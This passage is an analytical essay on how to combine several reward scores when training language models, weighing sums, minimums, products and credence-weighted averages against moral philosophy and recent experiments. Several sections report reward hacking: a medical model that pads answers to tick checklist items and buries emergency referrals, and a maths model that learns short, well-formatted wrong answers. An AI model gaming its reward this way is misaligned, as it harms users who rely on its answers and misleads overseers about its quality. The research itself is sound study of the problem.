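The distinction between confidence and importance doesn't require moral facts. Smith argued that it is a problem for noncognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express desires rather than beliefs, because a desire seems to have only one strength, which can't represent both. Lenman replies that noncognitivists can measure confidence by how sure they are that a cleverer and better-informed version of themselves would want something, and importance by how much that improved self would want it. For example, he is quite sure that his improved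 self would like him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether it thinks he should be married.

Many weights represent neither quantity. El Mabsout and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning experts relied on trial and error to design rewards. Someone who adjusted a weight until the model's behaviour looked right can't use new information about users or an argument about ethics to work out how to change it.

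### The argument for joint satisfaction

The case for reading the combined reward as joint satisfaction rests on four premises:

1. Several distinct principles apply to the same response.
2. A response can meet all of them.
3. Doing well on one principle does not make up for failing another.
4. The separate scores are enough to estimate how far, or how probably, a response meets them all.

Philosophers disagree about whether happiness, liberty and friendship all reduce to one "super value" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Value Pluralism*). If an answer matters only through its effect on people's well-being, then honesty and harmlessness both serve that one end, and a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. A developer can reply that separate requirements are still a sensible practical policy, because nobody can measure well-being from the text of an answer. Building inspectors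 similarly check wiring and foundations separately, and don't accept bad wiring because the foundations are good, although both matter only for safety. This reply leaves open whether there is one fundamental value or several.

The second premise fails in real dilemmas. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains language models to argue about moral dilemmas and rewards them for the quality of their arguments. A model could exploit this reward by proposing an easy compromise, so an automated solver first verifies that no option satisfies all the duties as encoded. If each duty in such a dilemma is scored 1 for pass and 0 for fail, the minimum and the product are 0 for every option, so training on either would not favor the least bad option over the worst.

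Graded scores make it possible to rank the options again. An option that scores 0.4 on each of two duties beats one that scores 0.9 and 0.1, by 0.4 to 0.1 under the minimum and by 0.16 to 0.09 under the product. But half-meeting both duties can be the worst choice, as when giving two patients half a dose each would save neither. In such cases the developer needs a rule about which duty takes priority, and neither formula provides one. The dilemmas in *Consistency Is Not Validity* passed a check for conflict, so they can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are. The question about the drain involves no such conflict, because it has answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.

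One objection to the third premise, and a serious one for the minimum, involves an answer that scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.69. Under the minimum it loses to B, which scores 0.70 on everything, although hardly anyone would choose B. The product prefers the better answer, by 0.676 to 0.343, because it lets high scores partly make up for a low one.

El Mabsout and colleagues show what can happen when a rule allows too much. In their toy model, two objectives compete, so that effort on one reduces success on the other. When competition is at its strongest, the fulfillment of each objective is

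$$f_0 = b_0(1-b_1) \qquad f_1 = b_1(1-b_0)$$

where $b_0$ and $b_1$ are the efforts, between 0 and 1. The sum $f_0+f_1$ is highest when one objective gets full effort and the other gets none, which gives fulfillments of 1 and 0. The minimum and the product are both highest when each objective gets half effort, which gives 0.25 and 0.25. El Mabsout and colleagues conclude that under competition a sum behaves much like "or". A developer who has to deliver both objectives can't use a rule that abandons one of them, even though the compromise halves the total.

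The last premise needs an assumption about how judgments on different principles depend on each other. Wang and colleagues assume independence because finding the joint probability from separate rewards is, in full generality, what they call "an impossible task". A developer who distrusts that assumption can only put upper and lower bounds on the joint probability, and these are often too far apart to be of much use.

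### The argument for choosing under uncertainty

The rival argument also has four premises:

1. The developer is unsure which of several moral theories is correct.
2. This uncertainty should affect what the developer does.
3. It should do so in the same way as uncertainty about facts.
4. The theories' verdicts are comparable on one scale.

Many developers would reject the first premise because they think of their principles as a specification for a product. Szabo and Modgil observe that societies, and even individuals, judge actions by different ethical theories that can conflict. A developer with settled views may still want a model that respects this disagreement. That is a good reason to consider several theories, but the weights would then measure each theory's support among users rather than the developer's credence in it.

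The philosopher Brian Weatherson rejects the second premise. In his example, Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He wouldn't enjoy the art, but he would lose nothing by visiting, and he thinks it possible but unlikely that appreciating beauty is good for him. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home. MacAskill and Ord reply that Bob would lose something by visiting, since he could spend the time on something he enjoys. They think that if he had two equally long routes home, he should take the one that passes great architecture.

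They support the premise with a choice between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto. Jane would enjoy the two equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare doesn't matter, but finds the opposite view plausible. Choosing the risotto can't be a moral mistake on either view, whereas choosing the foie gras might be.

Jane's choice is a problem for the minimum. Suppose both meals score 0.5 if animals don't matter, but if they do, the risotto scores 0.9 and the foie gras 0.6. Both meals then have a minimum of 0.5, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer the risotto, while the average and the product both favour it.

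MacAskill and Ord defend the third premise against the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to assign them chances. They give the example of a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet. They also describe a woman who is sure she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

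The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. According to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, several critics, including Gustafsson and Torpman, object that expected choiceworthiness is undefined unless theories share a unit. MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are easy. Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor differs from common-sense morality only on giving, so the judgments the two views share can serve as a common scale. Utilitarianism and a variant that ignores Richard Nixon's welfare can be compared in the same way. MacAskill and Ord concede that other pairs, perhaps including total and average utilitarianism, have no plausible common scale, and that their rule doesn't apply to those pairs.

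Even if all four premises hold, they lead to an average, not to a minimum or a product. MacAskill and Ord allow caution about moral theories, but only as much as is right about facts. This makes the minimum hard to defend, because the same caution about facts would mean judging every action by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Someone who did that would have no reason to prefer a safe road to a dangerous one if both could end in a fatal accident. The product is less extreme, but its defenders would still have to accept the same degree of caution in ordinary gambles.

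### Conjunction within theories and credences across them

A developer can be sure that some principles belong together and unsure which set of principles is correct. The natural rule is then to use a conjunction inside each theory and to average across theories:

$$V(a) = \sum_j c_j \prod_{i \in R_j} s_i(a)$$

Here $R_j$ is the set of principles that theory $j$ requires, and $c_j$ is the credence in that theory. Suppose theory 1 has a credence of 0.7 and requires honesty and harmlessness, while theory 2 has a credence of 0.3 and requires only helpfulness.

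| Response | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.380 | 0.95 | 0.551 |
| B | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.490 | 0.70 | 0.553 |
| C | 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.390 | 0.99 | 0.570 |

C wins, although the more probable theory ranks B first. B leads C by 0.10 on theory 1 but trails it by 0.29 on theory 2, and the larger gap outweighs theory 1's higher credence. B wins if the credence in theory 1 exceeds about 0.74.

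If the scores are probabilities and exactly one of the two theories is correct, C's total means that it has a 57% chance of being acceptable under the correct theory. The developer has to assume independence only between honesty and harmlessness, because no theory requires helpfulness together with anything else. Even under this rule, the dependence between honesty and harmlessness can decide the outcome. C still wins if theory 1 uses the minimum, with 0.717 to B's 0.700 and A's 0.565, but A wins with 0.530 if theory 1 uses the Łukasiewicz t-norm.

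Ignoring the grouping also changes the choice. If the developer treats honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness as three separate theories with credences of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, A wins with an average of 0.758, ahead of C with 0.735. A's high honesty score then makes up for its low harmlessness score, which theory 1 doesn't allow.

Duplicate theories and duplicate criteria need different remedies. Splitting theory 1 into two identical theories with a credence of 0.35 each changes nothing. Listing honesty twice inside theory 1 makes A win under the product, with 0.538, but has no effect under the minimum. If an answer scores 0 for harmlessness, theory 1's verdict falls to 0 but theory 2's is unaffected, so the answer's total can still reach 0.3.

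A theory with many requirements can lose almost all its influence when its scores are multiplied. Suppose theory 1 had ten requirements, and every available answer scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on each. The products would lie between 0.001 and 0.006, so theory 2 would decide nearly every choice despite its lower credence. This is reasonable if the scores are probabilities, because no answer is likely to satisfy theory 1, and the developer may as well pick one that would be acceptable if theory 2 is correct. It is a distortion if the scores are degrees of satisfaction, because an answer that half-meets each of ten requirements is not a near-total failure. The minimum or the geometric mean would keep theory 1's overall scores between 0.5 and 0.6.

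To train a model with this rule, a developer could use $\log V(a)$ as the reward, following the derivation by Wang and colleagues. If the base model gives A, B and C equally often, then with the filter strength used earlier ($\gamma = 0.05$), C makes up 49% of the answers, B 27% and A 25%.

Kolker and colleagues have published a planning method with a similar structure. Each moral theory draws on its own considerations, such as a utility function or a set of duties, and a separate ordering ranks the theories. In their test case, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla's house without permission. If he waits two hours for his regular delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Counting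 each death as −10, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4, so a utilitarian would take it, but a theory with a duty not to steal forbids it.

The method ranks theories instead of using credences, so nobody has to put a number on their confidence in utilitarianism. But someone who finds the duty not to steal slightly more plausible than utilitarianism has the same ranking as someone who is nearly certain of that duty, even though the two could reach opposite decisions about the insulin if they used credences.

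## What language model training shows about requiring all principles and summing them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that changing only the rule that combines scores can change what a model learns about giving medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions, each with a checklist of about 30 criteria. A judge model marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was a weighted sum of these marks.

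They then used a different judge to score the trained model on two measures. Coverage is its score on the detailed checklists of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, which resemble the checklists used in training. Appropriateness is its score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers also became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

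The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Grouping the criteria

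The paper's all-or-nothing groups are part of a method called ProRubric. It sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. It also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, for example that delaying urgent care forfeits the group's credit. A control experiment kept the original criteria word for word and only grouped them.

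| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of single criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric, one group for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
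| Sum, plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria recovered nothing. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but helped little, leaving appropriateness at 27.1. A strong penalty for drifting from the base model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly by preventing the model from learning, since coverage reached only 28.4.

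This is good evidence against summing many small criteria, but it doesn't show that a strict "and" is the best replacement. Partial credit within groups worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single mark from a judge who read the whole checklist. Adding one criterion, that the model should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness to 34.2 for the plain sum and 43.1 for ProRubric. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things the doctors' criteria test. A developer who knows what a checklist lacks should still add it, whatever the combination rule.

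ProRubric still allows compensation because it adds up the groups, so a model can fail one group and earn credit from the others. The ProRubric-trained model's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, and its appropriateness remained 17 points below the untrained model's. When two judges compared the answers without any checklist, one usually preferred ProRubric's model and the other usually preferred the untrained one.

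Training the model to imitate good answers, without any reward, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric, though the model then did worse on medical exam questions. The data could therefore teach appropriate answers, and the damage came from optimizing the summed reward.

The effect of summing also varies by domain. On a more general test of appropriateness, it lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered only about 3 points, while the full method recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria mattered more there than joining them with "and".

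### How much there is to learn from

Among the grouped rewards, putting the whole checklist into one group gave the lowest coverage, probably because the training algorithm often had nothing to learn from. For each question, it samples eight answers, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so it learns nothing when all eight get the same reward. With a single group, this happened for 63–66% of the questions sampled.

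If an answer meets each criterion independently with probability 0.8, it meets all of three criteria with probability 0.51 and all of ten with probability 0.11. The chance that eight such answers all get the same all-or-nothing reward is under 1% with three criteria and about 40% with ten.

The same effect appears in the formula for one group. If $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$, the expected credit changes with it at the rate

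$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\prod_j p_j=\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

multiplied by the group's share of the total weight. Improving on one criterion therefore pays in proportion to how likely the answer is to meet the rest of the group. The last missing piece earns nearly the group's full weight, and an isolated success earns almost nothing. Under a sum, each criterion earns the same however the others turn out.

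For graded scores, the rules differ as follows. The last column shows ten scores of 0.5, one of which rises to 0.6.

| Rule | Gain per unit increase in $s_i$ | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $1/n$ | 0.500 → 0.510 |
| Minimum | 1 if $s_i$ is the only lowest score, otherwise 0 | 0.500 → 0.500 |
| Product | product of the other scores | 0.00098 → 0.00117 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 above the floor, 0 on it | 0 → 0 |
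| Sum of log scores | $1/s_i$ | −6.93 → −6.75 |

Taking the logarithm of the product makes the reward rise with each score $s_i$ at a rate of $1/s_i$, which doesn't shrink when another score is near 0. The rate is highest for the lowest score, so the weakest principle has the most influence on training. A score of exactly 0 has no logarithm, so this method doesn't work for criteria scored only as met or unmet.

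Researchers first studied these gains in systems that train a neural network directly through logical formulas. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the example of a network that is fairly sure a picture shows a chair and that a second object is part of it, but can't tell what the second object is. Training with the rule that parts of chairs are cushions or armrests pushes the network towards "cushion", the likelier of the two, although nobody has labelled the picture. Van Krieken and colleagues found that many fuzzy operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for such training. The largest improvements came from mixing operators in ways that break the usual laws of logic, so the formulas that trained best did not faithfully represent "and".

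Their findings apply only partly to language models. Reinforcement learning compares the total rewards of sampled answers instead of differentiating the reward formula. The algorithm used here also divides the differences by their spread, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 has almost no effect. This makes a tiny product less of a problem, but implementations add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by 0. Fan and colleagues, whose training used averages, set this constant at 0.0001, which is not negligible next to the product's gain of 0.0002 in the table. The minimum can still rank sampled answers if their lowest scores differ.

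### When a sum stops teaching the hardest requirement

Summing rewards can also remove the signal a model needs to learn correct answers. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points out of 3. Once most sampled answers are like this, there are too few correct ones for the algorithm to reinforce. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% at the end.

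Combining the rewards with "and" would score those wrong answers 0, but Yuan and colleagues keep the sum and change its weights during training. For each reward, they measure how far it lags behind the others, how unstable it is and how little it has improved lately. They multiply the three measurements and give more weight to the rewards with the largest products. They call this a "soft conjunction" because a reward gets a lot of weight only when it has several of these problems at once. Accuracy rose to 60.7%, compared with 57.6% when they added the measurements instead.

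So multiplying helped, but it combined reasons for raising a weight, not requirements on an answer. A well-formatted wrong answer still earns some reward. The method also lowered the format score from 94.4 to 70.2, and the plain average of accuracy, format and length was higher under the fixed sum, at 75.4 against 66.8. The fixed sum therefore did better if all three count equally, as its weights assumed. Almost anyone would rather have correct answers, but better fixed weights were not enough to produce them, since giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward raised the fixed sum's accuracy only to 45.9%.

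The new method made much less difference when the three rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tended to rise together. It raised their average only from 78.9 to 79.5. If an answer that does well on one principle usually does well on the others, summing the rewards seldom sacrifices one principle for another.

### Multiplying, bending and gating rewards

*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares adding and multiplying rewards. The model trains on problems without an answer key. It restates each problem, answers both versions, and treats the answer that is most consistent across the two as correct. For the restated version, the reward is 1 for matching that answer and 0 otherwise, multiplied by one factor for format and another for variety. The researchers also tried a sum with matching weights. The model reached about the same final accuracy with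 either reward, although it learned slightly faster at first with the product.

The researchers credit the product with acting as a strict "AND" gate, but this property had little chance to affect the results of their comparison. They usually set the weight of each penalty to 0.1. A correct answer that incurs both penalties in full then scores 0.81 under the product and 0.80 under the sum. A wrong answer scores 0 under the product and between −0.2 and 0 under the sum. With these weights, good format cannot make up for a wrong answer under either rule, so one would expect similar results. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sums that do allow such compensation.

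Bending each reward before adding is another way to limit compensation. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a curve that economists use for risk-averse people, whose satisfaction rises more slowly the more they have. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness reward of $r$ becomes

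$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(r+1) & \text{if } r>0\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

An extra point of harmlessness adds 2 points below the threshold, but the rate falls to 0.25 once the reward reaches 3. The log-sigmoid curve also flattens as the reward rises. Under both curves, enough extra helpfulness can still offset low harmlessness. On the first curve, for example, it would have to make up the 6 points that a harmlessness reward of −3 subtracts.

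Maura-Rivero and colleagues left the helpfulness reward unchanged, trained Google's Gemma 2B on the sum, and had another language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on a plain sum. Leaving out ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The plain sum weighted the two rewards equally, so some of the gain may come from giving harmlessness more weight rather than from the curve. Without the doubled penalty below the threshold, the model dodged questions and became much less helpful. This is hard to explain either way, because a weaker penalty for harm should make the model dodge less.

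The curve comes from the theory of choice under risk, but the experiment involves no gamble between moral theories. The curve is used to prevent helpfulness from offsetting harm, which is a concern of the joint-satisfaction reading.

A developer can also apply the "and" to only some of the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes each criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets a reward of 0 if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of all the criteria. Models trained with this method to answer questions about images averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. The method also changed several other things, so this result doesn't show that the zero-reward gate helped.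 In Lv and colleagues' experiments, hard gating did worse than a flat sum. Still, dividing the criteria seems more sensible than applying one rule to a checklist that includes both emergency referrals and reminders to drink water.

### Scores that mean different things on different principles

All these rules assume that scores on different principles are comparable. Fan and colleagues studied one way this assumption fails. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the gap is 8 for one criterion and 2 for another, meeting the first adds four times as much to an unweighted sum. The sum therefore in effect gives more weight to criteria that the judge scores more decisively.

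Fan and colleagues got worse results when they tried the obvious remedy, which is to rescale each criterion so that answers failing it average 0 and answers meeting it average 1. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge on another dataset, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

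Rescaling makes the gaps equal but not the errors. Suppose the judge's scores on both criteria typically differ from their averages by 1. Dividing by the gaps of 8 and 2 turns these errors into 0.125 and 0.5, so the criterion the judge found harder to assess now adds four times as much noise. A large gap is partly a sign that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, and rescaling discards that information.

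Limiting extreme scores worked better. For each question, Fan and colleagues split all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high one, then limited scores to the range between the two clusters' medians. This raised the two figures to 77.22% and 42.12%. They also used the limited scores as a reward for training Mistral-7B, which then scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for the raw scores, 48.5 for probabilities and 43.3 before training. Nearly all the improvement in ranking came from the upper limit. Of all 1,964 groups, limiting only high scores ranked 1,004 correctly, and limiting both ends ranked 1,007. That fits the case for limiting compensation, since an upper limit stops one outstanding score from offsetting several failures.

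The study tested only averages, but its results suggest a problem for the minimum, which compares scores on different principles directly. If a cautious judge never gives more than 0.6 for harmlessness, harmlessness will be the lowest score for most decent answers, and the developer will effectively train on harmlessness alone. Rescaling the scores would fix the range but amplify the noise, which also distorts the minimum. Suppose two scores should both be 0.7, but one of them comes out as 0.5 or 0.9 equally often. The minimum then averages 0.6 instead of the correct 0.7, while the product still averages the correct 0.49.

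Rescaling against the other sampled answers could also give full marks for harmlessness to the least harmful of eight dangerous answers. Yu and colleagues guard against this with a fixed threshold. If no sampled answer exceeds it on a criterion, even the best gets at most 0.5. For log-sigmoid rewards, a reference response similarly fixes which reward counts as 0.5, but it doesn't equalize the gaps.

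Importance weights have the same problem. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gap, so a developer who gives honesty twice the weight of style may not be giving it twice the influence. When Fan and colleagues replaced equal weights with a benchmark's official ones, ranking improved in four of ten settings and got worse in four.

### What a benchmark can't measure

Two developers could multiply the same scores, one treating them as degrees of satisfaction and the other as probabilities. They would train identical models, so no benchmark result could favour either interpretation. To learn what the scores measure, they would have to look at how raters produced them. The experiments above, which kept the meaning of the scores fixed and changed the arithmetic, can show how much compensation a rule permits and whether a model can learn from it.

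They provide even less evidence about rival moral theories, because the criteria on a medical checklist all apply together. A developer can accept the doctors' criteria as an outside test whichever rule produced the model. Rival theories share no such test, since each sets its own standard for a good answer. Counting how often a model satisfies every theory would favour a conjunction from the start, as the definition of a win did in the experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues. Averaging the theories' verdicts by credence would favour the average in the same way.

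Someone who has chosen the minimum as a hedge can still use such experiments to check whether training raises the lowest score and how far the other scores fall. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on how cautious one should be about moral theories, and training runs don't measure that.
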